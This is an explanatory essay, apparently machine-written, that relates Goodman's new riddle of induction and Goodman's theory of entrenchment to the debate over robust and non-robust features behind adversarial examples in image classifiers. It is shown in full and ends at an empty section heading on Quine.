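# Goodman's new riddle of induction and the features neural networks learn

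## Goodman's riddle and what a network learns

The new riddle of induction is a problem about prediction that the American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) first published in 1946 and developed in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, such as from the emeralds already dug up to the next one. Goodman showed that the same observations can equally support incompatible general statements, so something other than the observations must explain why people trust one of those statements and reject the rest. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, notes that seventy years after the book, no answer is widely accepted and many philosophers have no confidence that one is possible.

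The riddle causes few problems in everyday life because people mostly agree on which predictions are absurd. Neural networks have made it a more practical problem, because a network that sorts photographs can predict very well from patterns that no person can see or name, and people have no shared judgment about which predictions from those patterns are reasonable.

### Two problems of induction

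David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, asked why anyone should expect the future to resemble the past. Bread has always nourished people, but it does not follow that tomorrow's loaf will. Appealing to the past success of such expectations already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Hume concluded that no justification exists. Goodman agreed, and thought it was a mistake to demand one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains, he observed that deduction is no better off. People defend a deductive step by citing a rule of logic, and they defend the rule by its fit with the steps they already accept, sometimes revising the rule and sometimes giving up the step. Goodman thought induction could be defended only in this way, and that the remaining task was to state the rules that good inductive reasoners follow.

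The rules of induction turned out to be hard to state. Even if the future resembles the past, we have to say in which respects. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son doesn't support the claim that all the men in the room are. Both inferences have the form "this A is B, so all As are B", so their grammar doesn't distinguish them. Goodman called predicates like "conducts electricity" *projectible*, meaning that their observed instances support predictions about unobserved cases. His riddle is to say which predicates are projectible, and why.

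### The emerald argument

The argument needs a date, which Goodman called *t*. Take 1 January 2030, the date that the computer scientists Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use when they bring the riddle into machine learning. Now define a new predicate. A thing is *grue* if someone examines it before 1 January 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. The argument goes like this:

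1. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far has been green.
2. All of those examinations took place before 2030, so every one of those emeralds is also grue, simply by the definition.
3. The plain rule of induction is that observing As that are B supports "all As are B".
4. By that rule the record supports "all emeralds are green". It supports "all emeralds are grue" just as strongly, because each entry in a gemmologist's notebook that reads "green" has a twin that reads "grue", and before 2030 the one is true exactly when the other is.
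5. An emerald that first comes to light in 2031 is grue only if it is blue. The same notebook therefore supports the prediction that this emerald will be green and the prediction that it will be blue.

(Strictly, "emerald" means green beryl, so a blue one is impossible. Philosophers have agreed to overlook this.)

In a grue world, the green emeralds all happen to be examined before the date and any examined later are blue, but no emerald changes colour. Aaronson and colleagues use a looser version, "green until January 1, 2030, and blue thereafter", which raises the same puzzle. Goodman's own version, which depends on when an emerald is examined, is the relevant one here.

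The choice of blue doesn't matter either. The second half of the definition could use red or square instead, and the date could be different. There are infinitely many predicates of this sort, and the plain rule is useless because, with a suitable one, it will support any prediction about the next emerald.

### Why "grue" is not simply a trick

The natural reply is that "grue" is illegitimate because its definition includes a date, unlike that of "green". The philosopher Rudolf Carnap argued along these lines in 1947, saying that good predicates are purely qualitative, while bad ones are "positional", meaning that their definitions refer to a particular time or place.

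Goodman answered by adding a partner for grue. A thing is *bleen* if someone examines it before 2030 and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. With both words in hand one can run the definitions backwards:

| A thing is … | if someone examines it before 2030 and it is … | or if nobody does and it is … |
|---|---|---|
| grue | green | blue |
| bleen | blue | green |
| green | grue | bleen |
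| blue | bleen | grue |

The last two rows are correct. A green emerald first found in 2031 is bleen, not grue, because something found that late must be blue to be grue. So "green" covers early finds that are grue and late finds that are bleen. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would need a date to explain "green", and so would think "green" was the contrived word.

The two pairs of definitions have the same length and the same form, and swapping the words turns one pair into the other. Hence counting the parts of a definition will not separate green from grue, and neither will looking for a date, until somebody has already decided which words are the basic ones. That decision is what needed defending in the first place. (A date is not a sure sign of a bad predicate in any case: another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "occurring within 30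 milliseconds of the big bang", which names a time and does honest work in cosmology.)

It is tempting to say that two green emeralds are at least really alike, whereas an early grue emerald and a late one are not. The philosopher of science Norton (2003), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, explains why this fails too. For any word "same" that English speakers define from green and blue, the other community can define a counterpart from grue and bleen, and by that standard it is the two green emeralds that differ. Simplicity suffers in the same way. Scorzato describes a trick that works on whole theories: bundle all the assumptions of a theory, however wild, into one new symbol Ξ, and write the theory as Ξ = 0. It now has a single, very short assumption. (He thinks that a restriction on what people can measure directly defeats the trick, but that is a proposal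 about how to choose languages, and so a concession that some choice is needed.)

Norton thinks the symmetry between green and grue is the only new thing in the riddle, and also the reason it fails. Hume had already said that patterns can continue in more than one way, and so had the economist and logician William Stanley Jevons in 1874. Goodman added an argument that *no* account of induction could ever prefer green, because whatever favours green must equally favour grue. But the symmetry is perfect only if one translates every other fact along with the colours. If the whole of science were translated this way, the two descriptions might well be two notations for the same facts, as two moving observers in relativity theory describe the same events in different coordinates, and there would be nothing to choose between. If some facts stay untranslated, they break the symmetry, and an account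 of induction can use them. On Norton's view, the riddle defeats only accounts that cannot use such facts, the most prominent of which is the plain rule in step 3, with no limit on the predicates it can take.

This seems right as a reply to the claim that the riddle is insoluble in principle. But it does not defend the plain rule, which is what matters here because a training set is very nearly a tally of instances. Something has to be added to the tally. Goodman proposed entrenchment, a measure of how often people have used a predicate in past predictions. Other philosophers have appealed to the structure of the world, or to some kind of simplicity that does not change with the language used.

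### How a classifier learns

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture as a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel, and outputs a label such as "cat" or "dog". A neural network does this through layers of simple arithmetic containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers collect correctly labelled pictures instead of writing down what a dog looks like. They start the weights at random values and compute a *loss*, a number that is high when the network's outputs match the labels badly. A training program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

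A network could in principle reach a low loss by memorising its pictures. To check for this, engineers hold back part of the collection, keep it out of training, and measure accuracy on that part afterwards. Mathematics can say something about why this sort of generalisation works. A classic theorem from the 1980s, which Aaronson and colleagues restate, goes roughly as follows: if the range of rules open to the learner is not too rich, and the learner finds a rule that fits enough randomly drawn examples, then with high probability the rule will also be right about nearly all further examples drawn from the same source. (Modern networks are usually far too flexible for the theorem to cover them, and they generalise anyway.)

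The words "from the same source" are crucial, as an example from Aaronson and colleagues shows. In a collection of cat and dog photographs, the top-left pixel is always red. A network might learn either of two rules from these photographs. Under the first, it labels cats "cat" and dogs "dog". Under the second, it does the same when the pixel is red but swaps the labels when the pixel is yellow. Both rules fit every training picture, and both get a perfect score on the held-out pictures, which come from the same collection and so also have red corners. The rules give different answers only for photographs with a yellow corner.

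The paper presents this as a modern version of Goodman's riddle, and the match is close. The red corner corresponds to "before 2030", and the held-out pictures correspond to more emeralds from the same notebook. The symmetry carries over too. One could set up a learner that expresses the switching rule simply and naturally but can express "cat or dog" only as a complicated compound, and that learner would learn the switching rule from the same photographs. No engineer expects a real network to behave like this. Both rules fit the same data, so the reason must lie in the learner's *inductive bias*, which is whatever leads a learner to prefer one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well.

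### Features, and when they are useful

We have so far discussed predicates and rules, but researchers who study neural networks talk about features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives definitions that researchers have since argued over in many papers. It considers a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and a distribution D from which pictures x are drawn with their correct labels.

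A **feature** is any function f that takes an input and returns a number. For example, a function that scores how furry a picture looks is a feature. For convenience, every feature is rescaled so that its average over D is 0 and its average square is 1.

A feature is **useful** (in full, ρ-useful, for some number ρ above zero) if it goes along with the correct label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

Here E stands for the average over D. The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature has the same sign as the correct label and negative when it has the opposite sign. Suppose D contains equal numbers of dogs (+1) and frogs (−1), and furriness averages 0.6 over the dogs and −0.6 over the frogs. Then the average of y · f(x) is 0.6, and furriness is useful for telling them apart. If the average were −0.6, flipping the feature's sign would make it equally useful.

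In this picture a classifier adds up its features, each multiplied by a weight, adds a constant b, and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total. (In a deep network the features are the outputs of the last layer but one, and training shapes them along with the weights.) The simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider is

−E[y · (b + Σ w_f · f(x))]

where w_f is the weight on feature f and the sum runs over the features. If one raises w_f a little, this loss falls at the rate E[y · f(x)], which is just the usefulness of f. Nothing else about the feature enters the calculation. It makes no difference whether f measures furriness or some faint regularity in the pixels that has no name. Tails and ears, the authors point out, have no special standing for a classifier over anything else that predicts the label as well.

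Usefulness also doesn't depend on whether f is like green or like grue. Suppose one feature is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and another has the same values when the corner pixel is red but the opposite values when it is yellow. Over the red-cornered collection, both have a usefulness of exactly 1. Usefulness is thus the counterpart of the gemmologist's notebook, since it measures how well a feature correlates with the label over a given distribution but not outside it.

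### The panda and the gibbon

In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that networks with excellent test scores would misclassify pictures that differed only very slightly from ones they classified correctly. The best-known example is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015). Goodfellow and colleagues took a photograph that GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They raised or lowered every number in the picture by 0.007, choosing whichever direction would increase the network's loss. On the scale the network used, 0.007 is about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The new picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

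A picture like this is an *adversarial example*, an input that somebody has altered by an amount that counts as small, so that a network misclassifies it while people see no relevant change. The network is wrong by a human standard, since the altered picture counts as a panda because people still call it one.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain how such a small change can have such a large effect. Suppose a feature is just a weighted sum of the n numbers in the picture, and each number is raised by ε if its weight is positive and lowered by ε if its weight is negative. Every change then increases the sum, which rises by ε × n × m in total, where m is the average size of a weight. With 100,000 numbers and ε = 0.007, the sum rises by 700 times the average size of a weight, although no single number has moved by more than 0.007. Random noise of the same size would have almost no effect on the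 sum, because the increases and decreases would mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are not plain weighted sums, but they argue that the networks behave enough like them for the same reasoning to apply.

An adversarial example made for one network often fools others, including networks that have a different design or were trained on different pictures. This makes the phenomenon harder to dismiss as a quirk of a single network.

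### Robust and non-robust features

With such examples in view, Ilyas and colleagues divide the useful features in two. They first fix a *perturbation set*, Δ(x), which holds the changes to a picture x that count as small. Usually these are all the changes below some fixed distance. A useful feature is **robustly useful** (in full, γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero) if it still goes along with the label after an adversary has made the worst allowed change to every picture:

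E[ inf y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, with the inf taken over all δ in Δ(x)

"Inf" (infimum) is in effect the lowest value that any allowed change δ can produce. A feature is **non-robust** if it is useful but fails this test for every γ ≥ 0. Its worst-case average is then below zero, so under attack it points, on average, to the wrong label.

Suppose, in the same invented example, that the allowed changes can move furriness by no more than 0.1. Its worst-case average is then 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so it is robust. Now suppose some faint texture averages 0.3 over dogs and −0.3 over frogs, and the allowed changes can always move it by 0.8 in the wrong direction. The texture helps on unaltered pictures, with a usefulness of 0.3, but its worst-case average is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, so it is non-robust. A network that gives it enough weight will have adversarial examples.

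Ilyas and colleagues admit that their definitions are broader than the idea behind them. For example, the sum of a robust, useful feature and a fragile one unrelated to the label counts as a useful non-robust feature, because the robust part makes it useful and an adversary can overturn it through the fragile part. They argue that their experiments rule out such compounds as the explanation of what networks do, but the definition alone still allows them, much as the plain rule of induction allows grue.

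Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues thought these showed that high test scores were a "Potemkin village", because networks had not learned the concepts that determine the correct label, only something that imitates them on natural pictures. Ilyas and colleagues trace the errors on these examples to features that do generalise well but that people happen not to perceive. Both sides accept the test scores, so a larger test set from the same source would not settle the matter. They disagree about whether such patterns are a proper basis for prediction.

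That raises two questions. One is whether anybody can say what makes a feature a legitimate basis for induction without appealing to what humans find salient. Usefulness is defined without reference to people, but the switching feature with the red corner fully meets that criterion. Robustness is more demanding, but it depends on a set of perturbations, which researchers generally choose based on what people would overlook. The other question is whether non-robust features are projectible. They might instead be gerrymandered, grouping pictures that have nothing relevant in common beyond the definition itself, or they might be artefacts produced by the interaction between the network and its data, as a lens flare is produced by the camera and the sun. An artefact can still carry information, so classifying these features as artefacts would not settle whether one may predict from them.

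## Two ways a learned feature could be like grue

People distrust grue for two reasons, which are easy to confuse. One is that grue agrees with green on every emerald observed so far but differs from it elsewhere. The other is that grue looks like an arbitrary grouping of green things observed before a certain time and blue things not observed by then.

A learned feature could be like grue by having a twin, meaning another feature that matches it on every case examined so far but differs on others. It could also be like grue by being a patchwork of unlike properties. Green has a twin too, which is grue, so having a twin cannot be what is wrong with grue. A patchwork may pass any number of checks on new cases. Someone who calls a network's features "grue-like" could mean either thing, and evidence against one charge may not count against the other.

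### Every feature has a twin

In 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several comments on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues. In one of them, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) explains in an aside why he avoids their definition of a non-robust feature, which he considers "vacuous". By that definition, every distribution has non-robust features, so finding some reveals nothing about the distribution. Worse, every robust feature f has a non-robust counterpart f′ that agrees with it on the data distribution. Whether a feature of the data counts as robust then depends on which functions one is willing to consider.

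Nakkiran doesn't construct a partner, but it is easy to do. The following example is only an illustration. An image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Engineers usually divide these by 255 before training, so every value in a stored picture is a multiple of 1/255. Let f be a robust feature with a usefulness of 0.8, and define its twin like this:

f′(x) = f(x) if every value in x is a multiple of 1/255, and −f(x) otherwise

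Every picture in the collection came from a file, so f and f′ give the same number on all of them, including the held-out ones, and both have a usefulness of 0.8. Adding 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest step a file can record, to a single value in each picture leaves the average for f at about 0.8. But it changes the sign of f′, whose average falls to about −0.8. An adversary could lower that average further by not altering the pictures that f′ already gets wrong. So f′ is useful and non-robust.

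The clause about 1/255 looks like an obvious cheat. But one can also start from f′:

f(x) = f′(x) if every value in x is a multiple of 1/255, and −f′(x) otherwise

The two definitions have the same length and form, just as those of green and grue do.

Requiring the altered pictures to be storable as files would exclude this twin, but if nearly every picture has a close neighbour that the distribution never produces, one can build another by flipping f on those neighbours. Collecting more data from the same source doesn't help either, because the pixel values in stored pictures are always multiples of 1/255. *Law without law* (2017), a paper on physics and algorithmic information theory, describes a similar twin for a yes-or-no test on a growing string of observations. The second test gives the same answers as the first up to some enormous length N and the opposite answers afterwards. In that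 case more data does eventually distinguish the two, once the string is longer than N, and the paper can dismiss the puzzle because its theorem promises success only in the long run.

Training can leave open how a network behaves away from the data, much as in the example of a rule about multiples of 1/255, though nobody expects a network to learn that rule. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) suggests that natural pictures occupy a small part of the space of possible pictures, and that the training objective is "essentially agnostic" to what the network does elsewhere.

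In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved something of this kind for a network with one hidden layer. They assume that all the data lie in a flat subspace, like dots on a sheet of paper in a room. Each training step changes a hidden unit's weights by a weighted sum of training examples, so the change lies in the sheet too. The part of the weights at right angles to the sheet therefore keeps its random starting value. Two networks that initially differ only in that part train identically and give identical outputs on the sheet, but they can differ anywhere off it. The random starting weights determine which of these networks the engineer gets.

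Melamed and colleagues show that when there are enough directions off the sheet, a small step in one of them can flip the network's answer, and the same step works for many inputs. Smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, make the network more robust to such steps. Real pictures only roughly fit the assumption that the data lie on a sheet. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and 216 directions account for 95% of the variance. The remaining 5% may still carry information about the label. The theorem shows how training can produce a twin, but it doesn't show that non-robust features generally arise this way.

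The usual answer to Nakkiran's objection is to count fewer functions as features. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, count only the units in the second-to-last layer of a trained network. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) derives its features from a network's tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one picture changes the output for another. This kernel breaks up mathematically into a definite list of functions. Some of them are useful but non-robust, which nothing guaranteed in advance.

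The definition is therefore not vacuous once somebody fixes a family of functions. But much of Nakkiran's criticism still holds. He wanted an "intrinsic" definition, one that depends only on the geometry of the data distribution, and a list taken from a particular network also depends on that network. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that a dataset may contain useful non-robust features that only certain network designs can learn.

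### Features made from pieces

A predicate with a patchwork definition can still be fit for prediction. In *The Disjunctive Riddle and the Grue-Paradox*, the philosopher Freitag imagines an urn of 100 balls from which somebody has drawn 99. The drawn balls all satisfy the predicate "drawn or green" because they were drawn. If that is all we know about them, it would be absurd to conclude that the last ball is green. But if we have looked at them and found them green, we can properly project "drawn or green" to the last ball and, since nobody has drawn it, conclude that it is green. Freitag concludes that whether we can project the predicate depends on why we believe that the sample satisfies it.

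One can similarly ask where a compound feature gets its usefulness. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, another of the *Distill* comments, makes this easy to see with features that are just weighted sums of the numbers in a picture:

f(x) = a·x / ‖a‖_Σ

Here a is the list of weights, and the Σ-norm ‖a‖_Σ is the standard deviation of the sum a·x over the data (each input having an average of zero). Dividing by it gives the feature an average square of 1. Suppose an adversary can add any change δ of size at most ε. Since the feature is linear, the change adds a·δ / ‖a‖_Σ to it, whatever the picture. The adversary picks the sign of δ to suit the label, so the worst case is the same for both labels:

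usefulness under attack = E[y · f(x)] − ε × ‖a‖_* / ‖a‖_Σ

The dual norm, ‖a‖_*, is the most that a change of size 1 can move the sum. If size means ordinary Euclidean length, the dual norm is the length of a. If the limit applies to each number in the picture separately, the dual norm is the total of the absolute weights, so a change of size ε can move the sum by up to ε × n × m, as in the panda example. Either way, the subtracted term compares how far an adversary can move the sum with how much the sum varies naturally, so a direction along which pictures hardly vary is fragile.

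Goh applied this formula to the trucks and frogs in CIFAR-10, using directions from a standard decomposition of the data. The directions that pick up fine detail were less useful and less robust than the others. Useful but fragile directions were "conspicuously absent", so Goh had to build them by combining other directions in two ways.

A *containment* mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. In an invented example, an adversary can change the inputs by a Euclidean length of up to ε = 0.02. The input x₁ has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with the label. The input x₂ has a standard deviation of 0.01 and is unrelated to both the label and x₁. The direction (1, 0), which is x₁ alone, scores 0.8 − 0.02 = 0.78 under attack. In the direction (1, 100), the two inputs contribute equally to the variance, so the standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, and the correlation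 falls to 0.8 / 1.41 = 0.57. The weights have a length of about 100, so the adversary can subtract 0.02 × 100 / 1.41, or about 1.41, which leaves a score of about −0.85.

An *ensemble* adds up many features that are each fragile and nearly useless. For example, 1,000 directions, each rescaled to a variance of 1, might each have a correlation of 0.03 with the label and be independent of one another among examples with the same label. Their sum averages +30 for one label and −30 for the other. Its variance is about 1,000 from the scatter within each label plus 900 from the difference between labels, so its standard deviation is about 43.6 and its correlation with the label is 30 / 43.6 = 0.69. If the values for each label follow a bell curve, the sign of a single direction matches the label about 51% of the time, and the sign of the sum matches it about 83% of the time.

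Whether this ensemble is fragile depends on how much the pictures varied along those directions before rescaling. If the original standard deviation was also 1, the adversary can hardly affect the sum, which still scores 0.67. If it was 0.01, the value used for the ensemble in the table, the score under attack is −0.76.

| Feature | Correlation with the label | Most the adversary can take off | Score under attack |
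|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ alone | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| x₂ alone | 0 | 2.00 | −2.00 |
| Containment, x₁ + 100x₂ | 0.57 | 1.41 | −0.85 |
| One weak direction | 0.03 | 2.00 | −1.97 |
| Ensemble of 1,000 weak directions | 0.69 | 1.45 | −0.76 |

Containments and ensembles both count as useful, non-robust features, with similar scores. But everything useful in the containment comes from x₁, and removing x₂ would make it more useful. The containment is the better candidate for a gerrymandered feature, since its parts are unrelated. In the ensemble, every part is slightly predictive of the label, and there is no robust part to extract. Goh thinks ensembles are closer to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind, and that containments expose a flaw in the definition. In 2019 nobody had a concise definition that separated the two.

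An experiment can distinguish between them, though. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture slightly so that a standard network would assign it to a different class, chosen by a fixed rule. They relabelled the picture with that class and trained a new network on the results. Engstrom and colleagues explain why this would fail if the original network had learned only containments, which we can illustrate with the invented numbers. Suppose there are two classes, and the adversary pushes x₁ + 100x₂ towards the wrong one. This moves x₂ by two standard deviations but hardly changes x₁. After the relabelling, x₂ correlates positively with the new label and x₁ correlates negatively with it. A network trained on these pictures gives x₁ a negative weight, so it does worse than chance on ordinary pictures, where x₂ doesn't help predict the class.

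With the ensemble, the same attack moves each direction by about 0.06 of its standard deviation, which is enough to turn a correlation of −0.03 with the new label into one of +0.03. The new network gives every direction the correct sign, so it does well on ordinary pictures. Containments alone can't explain the result of the actual experiment, in which the new network classified 43.7% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, when guessing would give 10%.

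Real networks need not follow either recipe exactly. *Feature Averaging* (2024) proves that, in a simplified setting, ordinary training makes each hidden unit learn a weighted average of useful features. The resulting network is accurate but fragile, even though robust networks for the same task exist. In the theory behind *Feature Purification* (2020), which *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) restates, a hidden unit learns a large part of one feature and small amounts of many others, and training on adversarial examples removes the small amounts. The original mixture has the structure of a containment, but the small additions are pieces of other real features of the data.

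Springer and colleagues tested whether non-robust features respond to small parts of patterns people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, or to unrelated regularities in the dataset. They trained a network on pictures in which only non-robust features correlated with the label, then tested it on pictures in which only the features of a robust network were useful. If the two kinds of feature had nothing in common, the network should do no better than chance. On a nine-class set of photographs, where chance is 11%, it scored between 24% and 31%. A control network, trained on pictures whose robust features indicated the wrong label, still scored 22% to 24%. (On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, the control scored only 11% to 14%.) So at least some non-robust features are fragments of familiar patterns, although the scores are low enough that many others could be unrelated to them.

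### Non-robust features have a track record

The main difference from grue is that anyone can already test non-robust features against robust ones. The two often disagree about pictures that already have labels, whereas nobody has yet checked a case where "grue" and "green" lead to different predictions. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Buckner (2020) applies Goodman's riddle to adversarial examples and accepts that non-robust features already pass the standard tests on natural data.

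Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, provide a comparison on 50,000 unaltered photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection. They used a standard network and one of the same design that engineers had trained to resist adversarial examples:

| | Robust network right | Robust network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network right | 33,071 | 5,002 |
| Standard network wrong | 2,140 | 9,787 |

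When only one of the networks was right, it was the standard one 70% of the time. To find out whether fine detail was responsible, Zhang and colleagues filtered it out of the pictures. The standard network then got only 23.7% right of the 5,002 pictures that it alone had got right before. With a milder filter, it got 31.8% right of the 2,140 that it alone had got wrong. They conclude that fine patterns help the standard network on some pictures and mislead it on others. Part of this change was inevitable, because the standard network had started with either all or none of the pictures right in each group, so its accuracy could move in only one direction. The experiment also compares whole networks, and a standard network uses robust features too. Even so, the fine patterns have a record of successes and failures, as any fallible clue might, and grue has no such record.

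Some adversarial examples do look more like the effect of twins. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained further copies of a network on the same data from different random starting weights. Such copies usually behave alike on the data, so an alteration that changes the label given by only one copy probably exploits a quirk of that copy. If it changes the labels given by the others too, it has probably altered something they all learned from the data. Crawford and colleagues then randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the altered pictures. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label 95% of the time, while those built with Nakkiran's method to fool a single network went back to the correct label 86% of the time. The researchers suspect a continuum between the two kinds.

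A non-robust feature that predicts well on held-out pictures is therefore not an untested rival of the robust ones. Test scores can show whether a faint texture predicts better than furriness. But each of these features also has a twin that reverses when the corner pixel is yellow. If every picture in the collection has a red corner, test scores can't distinguish either feature from its twin, so something else has to rule the twins out.

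## Projectible features are those people already use or notice

To rule out the twins, Goodman proposed looking at which words people have used to make predictions. They have used "green" this way for as long as they have had the word, and nobody has seriously used "grue". The American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine looked to perception instead, arguing that people notice some similarities and miss others because natural selection shaped their senses. For both philosophers, the difference between green and grue depends at least partly on facts about people.

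### Goodman's rules

Goodman's theory in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* starts from *actual projection*, which means adopting a hypothesis after some of its instances are found true but before anyone has examined the rest. To be a candidate for projection, a hypothesis must be supported (it has at least one true instance), unviolated (it has no false ones) and unexhausted (some instances remain unexamined).

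Grue hypotheses pass all three tests, so Goodman needed a way to choose between conflicting hypotheses. Dorst (2014) sets out his rule in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*. Given two hypotheses of the form "all As are B", one compares their A predicates with each other and their B predicates with each other. In Goodman's terms, a hypothesis *overrides* its rival if one of its predicates is much better entrenched than its counterpart and the other is at least as well entrenched. If two hypotheses conflict and neither is overridden, neither is projectible.

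"All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" are both supported, unviolated and unexhausted. They conflict over any emerald that nobody examines before 2030. Both hypotheses are about emeralds, so the choice between them depends on the predicates "green" and "grue". "Green" has a much longer history of use in predictions, so the green hypothesis overrides the grue one.

The rule also works when the odd predicate comes first in the hypothesis. Goodman defined an "emeruby" as an emerald examined before the date or a ruby not examined before it. All emerubies examined so far have been green, which seems to support "all emerubies are green" and so the prediction that rubies first examined after 2030 will be green. But "all rubies are red" overrides this hypothesis, because "ruby" is much better entrenched than "emeruby", while "red" and "green" are about equally entrenched.

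Entrenchment belongs to the class of things a predicate picks out, not to the word, so a newly coined synonym for "green" would be as well entrenched as "green".

Goodman didn't want to exclude predicates just because they were new, since science keeps needing new ones, as it once needed "radioactive." Under his rule, a predicate's lack of history counts against a hypothesis only when that hypothesis conflicts with a better entrenched one. A new predicate can also inherit entrenchment from a *parent predicate*, a predicate that applies to classes, including the class of things the new predicate picks out.

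For example, suppose someone has emptied several bags from a stack and found that each bag's marbles were all the same colour. One marble from a new bag, B, is red. Nobody has made predictions about "marble in bag B" before, but its parent, "bagful in this stack", is more familiar, and the earlier bags support the general claim that every bagful is uniform in colour. That claim supports the prediction that the rest of bag B is red. Goodman also considered a gerrymandered parent, "bagleet", which applies to bag B and to the world's naval fleets. Fleets tend to be uniform in colour too, but people have not used "bagleet" itself in predictions, so it does not make "marble in bag B" more projectible.

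### Does entrenchment only record luck?

Critics most often object that this theory describes our habits without justifying them. If people had happened to use "grue" from the start, the same rules would have favoured it.

Goodman accepted that the original choices of predicates were a matter of luck, calling them "chance choices sanctified by habit". He thought it was a mistake to ask why habit had picked the right predicates, because "the well entrenched predicates have thereby become the right ones". This follows from his view that rules of inference are justified by their fit with accepted practice. Dorst points out that most philosophers expect more from a justification, and so have tended to dismiss the theory without much argument. But Dorst also lists Robert Schwartz, Israel Scheffler, Joseph Ullian, Catherine Elgin and Ian Hacking as sympathetic to it. Creath (1978), in *A Query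 on Entrenchment*, grants that Goodman and his associates had defended the theory ingeniously against repeated attacks, but raises a further difficulty.

The best defence of entrenchment that Dorst finds is that the rival theories implicitly rely on it too. In 1960 the philosophers Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein proposed that a good predicate is one that a single picture can represent. One patch of green paint can represent green, but a picture of grue needs green paint for the early cases and blue for the late ones. Goodman replied that a patch of cross-hatching could represent grue. Barker and Achinstein could object that people don't normally represent colours that way, but then they would be relying on custom, which they might as well have done from the start.

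Dorst extends this reply to a proposal that Frank Jackson made in 1975. Jackson pointed out that the emeralds in our sample would still have been green, and so not grue, if nobody had examined them before the date. He concluded that this is why we can't project "grue" from them. But philosophers usually decide what would have happened by considering the imaginary situation most similar to the real one. Someone who grew up with "grue" might judge similarity differently and conclude that the emeralds would have been blue. Jackson's test therefore depends on the customary meaning of "similar".

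This argument shows that Goodman's opponents need a shared language to state their criteria, but the examples don't establish that the criteria pick out nothing beyond customary usage. Any criterion stated in words depends on what people customarily mean by those words. "Copper conducts electricity" depends on the customary meaning of "copper", but copper's conductivity doesn't depend on custom.

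New predicates raise another difficulty, because they have no history of use. When Marie and Pierre Curie introduced "radioactive" in 1898, they could equally have introduced a twin that applies to radioactive things examined before 2030 and to non-radioactive things not examined by then. The two words lead to opposite predictions about a sample of radium first examined in 2031. A defender can reply that "radioactive" inherits entrenchment from the parent predicate "physical property", which people have never applied to anything like the twin. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes we know which classes "physical property" has applied to all along.

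### Knowing which predicate people have used

Dorst's main objection is that we can't take this kind of knowledge for granted. To measure how entrenched the class of green things is, we have to know that people meant green, and not grue, when they said "green". But every object they have called green so far was also grue. Parents teach the word by pointing to grass and Christmas trees, which are both green and grue. They could add a description, but a learner could interpret its words in more than one way too.

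The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a similar problem about arithmetic in 1982, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. All your past sums then fit both addition and "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Kripke asked what makes it true that you meant addition by "plus", and not quus. If you reply that you meant the result of counting two heaps together, a sceptic can ask what you meant by "counting".

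Goodman can't easily give the natural answer, that people generalise from examples in similar ways because they have similar minds. He argued that minds could share a disposition to pick out green things only if some feature distinguished that class from its rivals, and he denied that any such feature exists. Counting only one's own past uses of "green" doesn't help either, because the question of which class one was using the word for comes up again.

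Goodman might reply that every philosophical problem depends on taking something as clear, and that he takes it as clear that people speak a common language. Dorst finds this arbitrary, because the same argument would cast doubt on what we know about emeralds and about other people's words. He leaves open whether we should accept Goodman's premises.

The obvious premise to give up is that only history distinguishes green from grue. If we can use facts about eyes, brains and light to work out what people mean by "green", we can know what is entrenched. But those facts also break the symmetry between green and grue, as Norton argued, so they could explain why green is projectible without appealing to entrenchment. Entrenchment might still be a convenient sign of projectibility, but it would no longer make a predicate projectible.

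### Quine and the innate spacing of qualities

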